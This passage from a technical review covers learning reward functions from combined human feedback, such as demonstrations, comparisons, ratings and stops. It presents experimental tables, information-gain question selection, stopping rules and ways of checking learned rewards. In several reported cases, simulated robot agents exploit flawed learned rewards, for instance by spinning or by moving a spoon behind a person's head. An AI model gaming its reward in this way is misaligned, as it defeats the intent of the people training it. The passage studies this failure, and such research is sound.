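This only partly removes the need to choose how much each kind of feedback should count. Baur and colleagues argue that it does remove the need, because every term is a log-probability of the same reward, but engineers still choose settings such as beta, which reflect how much they trust each kind, unless they estimate them from the feedback. The objective as written also averages the log-probabilities within each kind, whereas Bayes' rule adds them. With one demonstration and 64 preferences, averaging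 gives the demonstration as much weight in the objective as all the preferences together.

### Returns and reward distances with MAVRL

A program simulated all the feedback, using the true reward. The amounts differed by environment.

| Environments | Preferences | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stop signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three grid worlds | 64 | 1 | 64 | 256 |
| Acrobot and CartPole | 256 | 4 | 256 | 64 |
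| Lunar Lander | 256 | 32 | 256 | 256 |

Baur and colleagues trained agents on the learned rewards and scored them with the true reward. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches an agent trained on the true reward. A lucky or well-guided agent can score above 100. The results are averages of ten runs.

| Environment | Preferences | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | Best pair | All four |
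|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse reward | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 90.0 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 105.6 | 93.5 |

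No single kind of feedback was best in every environment, and the full combination did at least as well as any single kind in four of the six. In the grid with sparse reward, adding stops to the demonstration raised the score from 95.0 to 100.0. On Lunar Lander, 32 demonstrations alone scored 115.7, and adding the other three kinds lowered the score to 93.5. The full combination also included far more feedback (385 items in the grid worlds), so this table can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

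Maps of the learned rewards suggest how the kinds of feedback complement each other. Demonstrations gave confident estimates along the demonstrated path but left large areas uncertain. Preferences covered a larger area but sometimes produced high rewards for places the agent often passed through. Ratings identified the goal, and stops marked the areas to avoid.

In the grid worlds, the researchers could also compare the learned rewards directly with the true ones. The combination had EPIC distances of 0.481, 0.383 and 0.520, compared with 0.593, 0.413 and 0.622 for the best single kinds of feedback. The combined models' distances correspond to correlations with the true rewards of roughly 0.54, 0.71 and 0.46, so agents with near-perfect scores were following rewards only moderately similar to the true ones. In the grid with the trap, the reward learned from the demonstration had a distance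 of 0.708, which means almost no correlation.

The researchers also made the agent's moves in the grid worlds less reliable and trained new agents without refitting the rewards. The combined rewards held up better than single-type rewards under this change. On Lunar Lander, with stronger gravity and wind, agents trained on rewards from demonstrations alone or from all four kinds of feedback did much better than a policy that copied the demonstrator.

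An easier way to combine feedback is to train one reward model per kind and average their outputs. This scored 94.1 in the grid with sparse reward, 54.9 with the cliff, 47.3 with the trap and 59.9 on Lunar Lander. All but the sparse-reward score are well below MAVRL's main results. In the trap grid and on Lunar Lander, averaging also did much worse than the best single kind of feedback. One reason is that separate models can learn rewards on different scales. If a model fitted to one kind of feedback learns the "careful" weights, (0.5, 1), and another learns "speed only" multiplied by ten, (5, 0), their average is (2.75, 0.5). Clip A then scores 21 and clip B 16.5, because the model with the larger weights determines the ranking regardless of which model is more reliable.

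MAVRL was also about 30 times faster than a sampling-based Bayesian method in the grid worlds, taking roughly 5 seconds per reward model instead of 155, and it performed similarly or better.

### The same number of answers in total

To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, Baur and colleagues gave every combination of feedback kinds the same total of 64 items (256 on Lunar Lander). They used an automatic search to divide this total between the kinds and to tune the training settings.

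| Environment | Best single kind | Best pair | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with cliff | 61.6 (ratings) | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse reward | 70.0 (preferences) | 88.2 | 52.9 |
| Grid with trap | 74.5 (preferences) | 75.5 | 46.3 |
| Acrobot | 99.8 (ratings or stops) | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| CartPole | 100.0 (all kinds) | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 101.4 | 112.4 |

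Much of the advantage of using all four kinds of feedback disappeared. In two of the grid worlds, the full mixture scored 17 and 28 points below preferences alone, and in the third it only matched ratings. A well-chosen pair of feedback kinds did much better than any single kind in two grids. Acrobot and CartPole were too easy to show a difference, since nearly everything scored close to 100.

These figures are noisy, with standard errors above 10 points for many of the grid results. Demonstrations alone scored 45.4 in the cliff grid, compared with 80.4 in the main test, which used just one demonstration, so tuning and chance clearly matter too. The search also used the true return to evaluate each division of the feedback, which a real project could not do. Equal numbers of feedback items can also take different amounts of effort, because performing a whole task takes a person longer than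 pressing a stop button.

### When one kind of feedback is unreliable

Baur and colleagues then corrupted the feedback in the grid worlds without changing what the model assumed about it. They generated demonstrations with a beta of 0.1, which makes movement nearly random, while the model assumed 10. For preferences, the true beta was 0.01 and the assumed one was 5. They also added random errors to the ratings and made the simulated supervisor much less ready to intervene than the model assumed. The table shows the scores of agents trained with all four kinds of feedback.

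| Corrupted feedback | Cliff | Sparse reward | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| Preferences | 90.3 | 90.0 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Stops | 100.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Demonstrations | 38.1 | 50.0 | 73.0 |
| All four | 43.2 | 50.0 | 53.8 |

The combined model still performed well when preferences, ratings or stops were corrupted, although this seriously damaged most of the models that relied on one of them alone. With corrupted preferences, for example, the preference-only model scored 20.0 in the sparse-reward grid, while the combined model scored 90.0. Corrupted demonstrations did more harm, cutting the combined model's performance to 38% of its normal level in the cliff grid, 50% in the sparse-reward grid and 77% in the trap grid. In the first two grids, this was about as harmful as corrupting all the feedback.

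This is probably because each grid had only one demonstration. Sixty-four near-random preferences largely contradict one another, so no reward fits them well and their effects partly cancel. A single random path has no other demonstrations to offset it, and a model that assumes a beta of 10 treats every step as deliberate. The averaged objective also gives that path a full share of the weight. A method that relies on a one-shot demonstration should therefore start with a low beta for it, as DemPref does, unless there is evidence that the person performs the task well.

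### Adding the owner's reason

None of these experiments included justifications. MAVRL can accept any feedback that has a likelihood, including a reason given with a choice, whose likelihood follows from the chain rule. In the driving example, the demonstration and the answer "B over A" had raised the belief in "careful" to 0.86. Adding "because of the grass" raises it only to 0.89 under the rule that Hwang and colleagues used to simulate reasons. A joint model would need realistic figures for how often people with different priorities cite each reason, which simulated feedback cannot supply.

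## Choosing which feedback to ask for

An owner with ten minutes to spare could drive the car, compare clips or explain some choices, but there isn't time to do all three at length. Counting answers is a poor way to decide between them. As the equal-budget test by Baur and colleagues illustrated, the same number of answers can take very different amounts of effort. A program can instead rank each possible question by

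chance of a usable answer × expected information ÷ cost,

where the cost is the person's time or effort, including any wait while the program prepares the question.

### Measuring information

Uncertainty about the reward has a standard measure, entropy:

H = −sum over candidate rewards of P(reward) × log2 P(reward).

Two equally likely candidates give an entropy of 1 bit, and eight give 3 bits. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability. Ghosal and colleagues use an equivalent form that is easier to compute:

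sum over rewards and answers of P(reward) × P(answer | reward) × log2 [P(answer | reward) ÷ P(answer)].

The program needs only its current beliefs and the choice formula, so it doesn't have to work out new beliefs for every possible answer.

Comparing clips A and B gives 0.160 bits of information about which of the two hypotheses about the car's owner is true. A demonstration, in which the owner may drive A, B or C, gives 0.157 bits. The extra option doesn't help, because an owner who drives C avoids choosing between A and B, which is the most revealing choice. If driving takes 30 seconds and comparing takes 10, the comparison gives about three times as much information per second.

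### When a demonstration is worth its cost

Demonstrations do better when there are many possibilities to separate. Suppose the owner has one favourite among eight routes through a town and likes the other seven equally. When driving, the owner takes the favourite 80% of the time and otherwise takes one of the others at random. When comparing two routes, the owner always picks the favourite if it is one of the two and otherwise chooses at random. A demonstration again takes 30 seconds and a comparison takes 10.

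| Question | Expected information | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, at the start | 1.72 bits | 3.4 |
| Comparison, at the start | 0.25 bits | 1.5 |
| Second demonstration | 0.65 bits | 1.3 |
| Comparison, after one demonstration | 0.34 bits | 2.0 |

The program should ask for one demonstration and then switch to comparisons. At the start, a pair of routes has only a one-in-four chance of including the favourite, so most comparisons would be wasted. A second demonstration would mostly repeat the first, but comparisons become more informative after the first demonstration because the program can put the demonstrated route in the next pair.

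Skipped comparisons can reverse this order. If the owner skips 30% of comparisons, their value falls to 1.4 bits per minute, still slightly more than a second demonstration provides. If the owner answers fewer than about 63%, a second demonstration is the better choice. In the DROPJ study, both annotators skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, or about 29%.

### Misjudging how reliable the person is

Suppose the controls are difficult and the owner manages to drive the favourite route only 30% of the time. The first demonstration then provides 0.3 bits per minute, a fifth as much as a comparison. A program that still assumes 80% will wrongly ask for the demonstration, then assign an 80% probability to the demonstrated route being the favourite when it should assign 30%.

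Ghosal and colleagues studied both mistakes in simulated 10 × 10 grids, where the reward depended on the colour of each tile and the program considered 1,000 candidate rewards. Even when they gave every type of feedback the same beta, demonstrations were most informative when beta was high, and comparisons when it was low. A person who chooses almost at random from all possible paths will usually pick an uninformative one, whereas a well-chosen comparison offers only two options, both of them informative.

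The researchers then gave the program the correct beta either for choosing questions or for interpreting answers. In one test, the simulated person had a beta of 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, while the default assumption was 1 for both. The correct values mattered more for choosing questions, because the program needed them to identify comparisons as the more reliable type. In another test, demonstrations were the most reliable type, but the program overestimated all the betas. It still mostly asked for demonstrations, so the main damage came from giving the answers too much weight.

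People's errors are partly systematic, and a fitted beta can partly compensate for this. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a demonstrator who was short-sighted and also paid too much attention to intense moments. On a scale where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is random behaviour, the loss was 0.37 with beta set to 1, 0.11 with a fitted beta and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases. Fitting beta didn't help with a demonstrator who was too optimistic about what would happen next. Comparisons should be less affected by that kind of bias, since someone who misjudges how a car handles can still judge a drive that has already happened.

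The evidence from people is limited to seven participants, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. Fitting beta instead of setting it to 1 improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34). The clearest improvement came when the program could choose between the two types of feedback (p = 0.0001). However, the researchers deliberately made demonstrating hard, with a grid that advanced six steps per second and an agent that kept sliding if nobody pressed a key. The study therefore supports measuring reliability, but it doesn't show that comparisons are generally better than demonstrations. It also left out the time and effort each answer took.

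### Choosing the situation as well as the format

The program also has to choose which situations to ask about, because a question about an empty stretch of road tells it little about collisions, whatever form the question takes. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a method that chooses both the situation and the form of the question. In their setting, the robot already has a reward for its task and has to learn a penalty for side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way.

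The program groups similar states into clusters. After each round of feedback, it measures how far the person's answers differed from its previous predictions in each cluster, and takes more of its next questions from the clusters with the largest errors. It then picks the format f with the highest value of

chance of an answer in f ÷ (V × cost of f) + √(log t ÷ number of answers received in f),

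where t is the current round. The second term favours formats that the program has rarely used. V is the mismatch that remains between the answers and the model's predictions after training on feedback in that format.

Anand and Saisubramanian call V the information gain, but unlike the expected gain defined above, it describes past answers instead of possible future ones. A smaller V gives a higher score, so the rule favours formats whose answers the model has already learned to reproduce. This is a reasonable sign that a format is easy to learn from, but not that the next answer will be informative.

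The journal version, *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), tests the method on a robot arm that had to deliver two objects without hitting obstacles. Thirty people each trained it in four ways. They could approve an action, correct it, choose the safer of two actions or guide the arm themselves. Beforehand, they practised each format and rated how likely they were to answer in it and how much effort it took. The table shows the average penalty for collisions and the workload on a seven-point scale.

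| Way of choosing questions | Collision penalty | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive states and formats | 3.83 | 2.34 |
| Method of Ghosal and colleagues | 5.00 | 2.64 |
| Adaptive states, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 2.56 |
| Random states, adaptive formats | 11.55 | 2.26 |

Choosing the right states mattered at least as much as choosing the format, since adaptive formats did worst when the states were random. The lead over the method of Ghosal and colleagues is much less certain, because it is about the size of the standard error (1.21) and the article reports no significance test for it. The workload difference between those two methods was not significant. Among the individual formats, approval was significantly easier than guiding the arm (2.11 against 2.62).

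The method assumes that every answer is correct, but one of its feedback formats produces false labels. When both actions are unsafe, the person still has to pick one, and the program records that action as acceptable. An "equally bad" option would avoid this.

### Demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and critiques

*Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) presents INQUIRE, a program that calculates the expected information gain from asking for a demonstration, a correction to a trajectory, a choice between two trajectories, or a critique (a rating of good or bad). It uses sampled trajectories in place of the full set of possible ones, so it can compare all four kinds of question using the same table of returns.

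In simulation, INQUIRE made 20 queries per task. When all feedback types had equal costs, it requested one demonstration and then almost only comparisons in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, where demonstrations were not available, it requested 14 to 18 corrections before switching to comparisons. When Callaghan assigned costs of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to a critique, INQUIRE requested more critiques.

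INQUIRE learned better on average than programs limited to one kind of question, and better than DemPref, which used three demonstrations followed by comparisons. Its advantage was most consistent when all questions had to start from the same state, where repeated demonstrations are nearly identical. But the simulated teacher never made mistakes, and beta, which represents the teacher's reliability, was set to 20 for every kind of feedback. The results of Ghosal and colleagues suggest that such high reliability favours demonstrations, so INQUIRE might order its questions differently with human teachers.

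How a method accounts for cost also affects the order in which it asks for feedback. INQUIRE divides information by the logarithm of the cost, so a demonstration with twice the cost of a comparison needs only 1.3 times as much information to be chosen over it. In the example with eight routes, INQUIRE would ask for a second demonstration rather than a comparison. The choice can depend on whether costs are measured in seconds or minutes, because changing the unit changes the ratio of the logarithms. Dividing by the cost itself avoids this dependence on the unit.

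A later experiment in the same thesis is a reason to be cautious about choosing feedback by information alone. A simulated teacher taught an agent to arrange pizza toppings, under nine combinations of teacher and agent reward formulas. In six of them, agents that had asked only for demonstrations scored higher after 20 questions than agents that had chosen among all four kinds of feedback. They tied in two and scored lower in one. The agents ignored how much work each kind of feedback takes, so this doesn't show that demonstrations are worth the extra effort.

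Callaghan also had 11 people teach agents that chose which ten questions to ask in each session. As in simulation, the agents often moved from demonstrations or corrections to comparisons. But in a spacecraft landing task, one version of the agent got worse as it asked more questions. The study had no group limited to one kind of question, so it doesn't show whether choosing among several kinds helped people teach.

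### Asking questions in several environments

More answers from one track may not help if the track never includes the right question, as with the puddles that were missing from every clip. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats each error-free answer as a constraint on the reward weights. "B over A" means the grass penalty is at least as large as the tile weight. Demonstrating clip B also gives "B over C", which means the tile weight isn't negative. One demonstration can therefore supply many constraints, while a comparison supplies one.

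In a small grid with two features, the researchers measured how much of the space of possible weights remained after 1 to 20 pieces of feedback. Demonstrations left the least, however many pieces were given. Comparisons left almost as little after 15 or more, while corrections and stops levelled off with much more of the space remaining.

With unlimited answers, comparisons are the most informative feedback, because they can rank any two trajectories. A demonstration of clip B never shows how A compares with C. But if an owner who makes no errors compares A with C and says they are equally good, the grass penalty must be exactly twice the tile weight.

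Even unlimited answers from one environment cannot settle a weight like the one on puddles, as Larian and colleagues proved in general form. They designed a two-stage method, HSCOT, to deal with this:

1. List every constraint that feedback in the available environments could provide.
2. Repeatedly add the environment that supplies the most constraints not yet covered.
3. Within the chosen environments, repeatedly add the piece of feedback that covers the most remaining constraints.

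The tests of HSCOT used two simulated domains, each with 50 layouts, and kept ten layouts aside for evaluation. Over ten runs, rewards taught by HSCOT led to no loss of return on the unseen layouts in one domain and almost none in the other. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback did worse. HSCOT also used fewer environments, for example 4.3 instead of 5.2 with demonstrations in the first domain.

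Random feedback is a weak baseline, though, and HSCOT is for a teacher who already knows the reward. A program that is still learning the reward cannot list the correct answers in advance, but it could adapt HSCOT by estimating information gain across several environments before choosing a question. In a grid with lava, random comparisons were less informative than emergency stops because the two paths rarely differed in whether they touched lava, which suggests looking for pairs that do differ in this way.

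### When to stop asking

A program can stop when it is sure of the reward, or when it is sure that its behaviour is good enough. Larian, Belsare and colleagues, in *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, compared the two approaches. The entropy rule calculates

confidence = (maximum entropy − current entropy) ÷ (maximum entropy − minimum entropy)

and stops when the result passes a threshold. The regret rule instead uses

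normalised regret = (best possible return − agent's return) ÷ (best possible return − random policy's return).

The true reward is unknown, so the program samples candidates from its current probability distribution over rewards and calculates the regret under each. It stops when the regret is below a chosen limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

In the driving example, the owner's demonstration and one comparison raised the belief in "careful" to 0.86, so the car would drive clip B. If the owner is careful, the regret is zero. If the owner cares only about speed, the best return is 4 and clip B's return is 3, so the regret is 1. Choosing a clip at random also averages 3, so there is a 14% chance that the car is doing no better than random. A program that requires 95% certainty of low regret should ask another question.

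The two rules differ most when some of the uncertainty doesn't matter. Suppose the program has ruled out "speed only" and considers two hypotheses equally likely: "careful", with the usual weights of (0.5, 1), and "very careful", with weights of (0.5, 2). The entropy is still 1 bit, so the program may keep asking for feedback under the entropy rule. Under the regret rule it stops, because both owners want clip B and the regret is zero. But on another track, one step on grass might gain three tiles, which are worth 1.5 to either owner. A careful owner would accept that because they count the step as a loss of 1, but a very careful owner counts it as a loss of 2 and would not. The program should therefore calculate regret on all the tracks where the car will drive.

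Larian and colleagues tested the rules over 20 runs in a simulated grid, using up to 15 demonstrations or 40 pieces of another type of feedback. They scored each rule with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a rule stops too early or fails to stop once the feedback is sufficient. The regret rule beat the entropy rule for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. For emergency stops, however, it scored only 0.05, and a simpler rule that stops once the policy no longer changes scored 0.07, so neither was usable.

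The upper estimate of regret fell almost to zero after four demonstrations, but with comparisons it levelled off above zero. Corrections reduced regret faster than comparisons, even though comparisons reduced uncertainty about the reward more. The feedback that most reduces uncertainty about the reward therefore does not always improve behaviour most.

The adaptive method for side effects uses a third rule, stopping when the model's predictions agree closely enough with the person's answers. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* reports similar penalties in three simulated domains with this rule and with a larger fixed budget of 400. Agreement with past answers is weaker evidence than low regret, because the person may not have been asked about the situation where the model is wrong.

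### A decision table

The table lists starting points based on these findings and those of earlier sections. "Direct" means researchers compared the suggested approach with an alternative, and "inference" means the suggestion goes beyond what they tested. Where two rows conflict, readers can choose between them by roughly estimating how much usable information each approach would yield per minute.

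| Situation | What to ask for | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The person can perform the task well | One demonstration, then comparisons | Direct, in simulation: Bıyık and colleagues found that one demonstration replaced 10 to 25 questions |
| The person finds the task hard to perform | Comparisons, with a low beta for any demonstration | Direct, in simulation: Ghosal and colleagues compared the information from each type |
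| Unsafe behaviour can be shown safely, as in a simulator | Comparisons with safety reasons, on clips that include deliberate mistakes | Direct for the reasons, from one driving study by Kazantzidis and colleagues; inference for the deliberate mistakes |
| Unsafe behaviour cannot be shown safely | Judgements of clips that end near the hazard, and approval of proposed actions | Inference, partly from the game in which Rahtz and colleagues removed all recordings of accidents |
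| The person can name the important features | Comparisons of each feature, or reasons that name features | Direct, in simulation: Peng and colleagues needed fewer examples than with plain comparisons |
| Nobody can name the important features | Comparisons of whole clips, with a neural network as the reward model | Direct for the network, in simulation by Mehta and Losey; inference for relying on comparisons |
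| The person has a few minutes | One demonstration if they can perform the task, otherwise a few carefully chosen comparisons | Direct for demonstrations, with an error-free simulated teacher: Larian and colleagues; inference for people |
| The person has about an hour | Several hundred comparisons, at about eight seconds each with reasons | Direct against step-by-step labels, in the same driving study; inference against demonstrations |

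## Checking whether a learned reward is accurate and interpretable

A reward model that fits the feedback may still be wrong, and the usual ways of checking it can give conflicting results. An agent can fail even when trained on a reward model that predicts people's choices almost perfectly, and can do well when trained on a reward that barely correlates with the true one. Explanations also need testing, because the stated reason for a score may have no effect on that score.

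### Six kinds of feedback in ten environments

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues compared six kinds of simulated feedback in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They used ten environments: six with simulated robots that walk, run or swim, one with a robot arm, and three with highway driving. In each, they sampled 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps from agents at different stages of training, so the data included both clumsy and skilled behaviour. For the last two kinds of feedback in the table, they instead grouped similar states and actions into 10,000 clusters. The "experts" are agents trained on the true reward.

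| Feedback | What the program supplied | Loss for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10, based on the segment's return | Squared error between predicted return and score |
| Comparison | Which of two segments has the higher return | Bradley–Terry |
| Demonstration | A segment performed by an expert | Bradley–Terry, with the expert preferred to random behaviour |
| Correction | An expert's better attempt from the same starting point | Bradley–Terry, with the correction preferred to the original |
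| Description | The average reward of a cluster | Squared error between predicted and stated reward |
| Descriptive preference | Which of two clusters has the higher average reward | Bradley–Terry |

Metz and colleagues then held each reward model fixed and trained new agents on it, using five datasets per environment. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the experts. On Swimmer and Ant (a four-legged robot), agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences usually worked best, though demonstrations worked best on Swimmer. Comparisons, the standard kind of feedback, had no general advantage.

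This ranking is weak evidence about which feedback to collect from people. Ten thousand demonstrated segments contain up to 500,000 steps of expert performance, far more than a one-shot demonstration provides. Descriptions had an even bigger advantage, because each one gave the model the average true reward for one small region, a number few people could supply.

The researchers also added errors of comparable size to all six kinds of feedback. Ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than descriptions did. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents, especially those trained with corrections, possibly because noise mostly flips the labels of nearly equal pairs, so the model learns more from clear differences.

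Combining the six models had mixed success. One version averaged their outputs, and another gave more weight to the models that were more certain. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the combination matched the best single kind of feedback. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, it did no better than the average single kind. In preliminary trials on HalfCheetah, combinations did better without corrections, the weakest component, so adding a poor source can make the combination worse.

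The two measures of accuracy often gave conflicting results. On the six robots, most kinds of feedback gave rewards that correlated highly with the true reward, but demonstrations and corrections did not. On Ant, highly correlated rewards produced agents that performed poorly. On Humanoid, the correlations were lower than for the other robots, yet agents performed nearly as well as the experts, particularly with rewards learned from demonstrations.

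### How a good score and a bad agent go together

An agent may find high-scoring behaviour unlike anything in the clips used to test its reward model.

Suppose a model has learned to penalise grass correctly but to reward distance driven, at 0.5 per tile-length, instead of new tiles covered. In clips A, B and C the car never crosses the same tile twice, so the learned returns equal the true returns under "careful" and correlate perfectly with them. But a car that circles on the spot might drive ten tile-lengths while covering one new tile. Its learned return would be 5, higher than clip B's 3, but its true return would be 0.5.

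Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, produced this failure in three simulated robot-arm tasks. They trained each reward model on 52,326 error-free preferences, far more than most projects can collect, and gave it all the information needed to recover the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
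|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. In the feeding task, the model had learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth, when it should have used the distance. The two are the same while the spoon is in front of the face, as it was in most of the training data. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot got more reward by moving the spoon behind the person's head.

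Tien and colleagues could rule out poor training as the cause of the agents' failures. The learned reward gave the failed reaching agent an average return of 45.0 and the successful one only 3.4, so the failed agent had optimized the learned reward well. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speed of each joint, improved the reaching agent drastically but raised held-out accuracy only slightly. Across their experiments, accuracy did not reliably predict how well agents performed, and some reward models with over 99% accuracy still produced bad agents.

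### How a poor score and a good agent go together

An agent can choose the best available behaviour as long as the reward model scores that behaviour highest. Suppose the earlier clips A, B and C are joined by clip D, in which the car covers no tiles and spends two steps on grass. Their true returns under "careful" are 2, 3, 2 and −2. A model that scores them 0, 1, 0 and 0.5 has a correlation of only 0.04 with the true returns, because it ranks the worst clip second. An agent that can choose any of the four still picks clip B, which has the highest true return.

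Demonstrations tend to produce rewards like this. Metz and colleagues trained that model only to tell expert behaviour from random behaviour, so it did not have to learn to rank mediocre behaviour correctly. Plain correlation also treats harmless shaping as error, whereas EPIC ignores it. But shaping cannot explain every such case, since in grid worlds Baur and colleagues found near-perfect agents whose learned rewards were only moderately close to the true ones by EPIC.

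If the reward model will be used to train one agent for one familiar track, the agent's behaviour is the better test. In other cases, clip B may not be possible, and errors in the lower ranks matter, as Gleave and colleagues pointed out.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Researchers call a reward model interpretable when a person can read the reward function, when the model gives a reason along with its score, or when it reports how uncertain the score is. A model can have any one of these properties without the others.

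Uncertainty explains the least of the three. It can show the owner where more feedback would help, but not what the model rewards. The estimate often comes from disagreement among several models, and models trained on the same clips may share a mistake. If no training clip shows a car circling, all of them may give circling a high score. Certainty weights did not make the combination perform well on Walker2d, and Metz and colleagues, who used them, suspect they were poorly calibrated.

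### Rewards in the form of a tree

A weighted sum of named features is easy to read, but it can express only simple preferences. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023) describes reward trees as a compromise between such sums and neural networks. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a state and action, such as whether the goal is more than 5.84 away. Each path ends in a leaf with a fixed reward.

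Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, build a tree from graded preferences as follows:

1. Find a score for each whole trajectory that best fits the preferences, using a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model.
2. Divide each trajectory's score equally among its steps.
3. Set the reward of each leaf to the average of these step scores over all the steps that fall in it, and record their variance as a measure of uncertainty.
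4. Add the question that most reduces the total squared error within the leaves, and repeat until the tree reaches a size limit.
5. Remove questions one at a time, and keep the version with the lowest sum of preference error and a penalty for each leaf.
6. Ask for more preferences, favouring trajectories whose scores are high or uncertain, and update the tree.

Suppose clips A, B and C last ten steps each and have estimated scores of 2, 3 and 2. The tree first asks "Is the car on the grass?" The grass leaf contains only two steps, both from clip A, so its reward is 0.20. The road leaf contains the other 28 steps and has a reward of (8 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.2) ÷ 28, or 0.24. The tree correctly ranks B above A, but the penalty for grass is tiny because dividing clip A's score equally among its steps gives the grass steps some of the credit for its fast driving. The tree also scores B and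 C the same until another question separates fast driving from slow.

Bewley and Lecue tested the method in four simulated environments with 600 to 620 preferences each, about an hour's work. With simulated answers, agents performed as well as one trained on the true reward in two environments and slightly worse in the other two. With answers pooled from 62 people, the method worked for landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum, but failed for a maze and for a car that had to drive to a goal.

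The car's tree had only eight leaves, so the researchers could see what had gone wrong. Near the top, the tree rewarded being near the goal. Further down, it penalised leaving a narrow strip along the starting line and gave small rewards for facing away from the goal. The car had always started facing right, and in most successful recordings it had driven straight ahead to a goal on the right. The model had wrongly learned that staying in the strip was part of the task. In one late episode, the agent drove straight ahead for all 200 steps with the goal behind it.

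The trees also showed when a reward was too loose. One person gave answers while the spacecraft was learning, and the first tree rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, so the spacecraft crashed. When the same number of answers was spread over more of the training, the new tree penalised fast descents and the spacecraft landed softly.

In these examples, the researchers already knew from the true reward that the agents had failed. The trees helped them explain those failures, which is easier than spotting unknown ones. The researchers did not test whether other people could find the faults by reading the trees.

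In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) measured how much performance an agent loses when it uses a readable reward. They used 1,000 simulated preferences in each of three aircraft tasks: following another jet, chasing it and landing. The table shows the median loss over ten runs, where 0 matches an agent with the true reward and 1 matches random behaviour. The newer method builds its trees from questions that directly reduce the number of wrongly predicted preferences.

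| Task | Neural network | Newer tree | Original tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

Similarly, in the following and landing tasks, the newer trees predicted the preferences more accurately than the neural networks did, but agents using the trees performed worse.

The best tree for the chasing task had 17 leaves. It captured the altitude below which the true reward drops sharply, but not the ideal distance from the other jet, and it used some irrelevant features. Bewley and colleagues could also trace the tree's rewards back to individual answers, which can't be done in the same way with a neural network. For example, in 49 comparisons, one jet had flown below the altitude limit and the other had not, and all 49 answers favoured the one that stayed above.

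A tree is readable only if people can understand the features it uses. DROPJ describes each image with 32 numbers, so a tree built on them might contain a rule such as "number 17 is above 0.4", which would mean nothing to the owner.

### Does the stated reason affect the score?

A model that takes images as input can also output a tag giving a reason, such as "grass", but this may not solve the problem. In the network that Nayak and colleagues trained, the tag and reward outputs share only a hidden layer, so the tag need not explain the reward.

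Suppose the hidden layer represents contact with grass and skidding, but the tag output depends only on contact with grass and the reward output only on skidding. If every car that touched the grass in the training clips also skidded, both outputs fit the feedback and do well on held-out clips. When a car later rolls onto the grass without skidding, the tag output is "grass" but the reward doesn't fall.

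We can test whether the named feature affects the score by changing it and holding everything else fixed. If we remove the two steps on grass from clip A and keep its eight tiles, the score from a model with the "careful" weights rises from 2 to 4. A model with the "speed only" weights gives 4 both times, so grass cannot be the reason for any of its scores.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied this test in both directions to three language-model reward models that output only a number. Given two responses, a separate language model, the explainer, suggests a behaviour that may explain why one scored higher, such as breaking the answer into ordered steps. Another language model adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score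 and removing it lowers the score. The researchers also used the results to train the explainer, rewarding explanations that passed more highly than those that failed.

The table covers 300 new pairs of responses for each reward model, with three explanations per pair. The last column shows how often the explanations were enough to predict which response the reward model had scored higher.

| Source of explanations | Passed in both directions | Predicted the ranking |
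|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 19–23% | 72–74% |
| GPT-4o | 35–38% | 75–79% |
| Explainer trained on test results | 38–48% | 82–92% |

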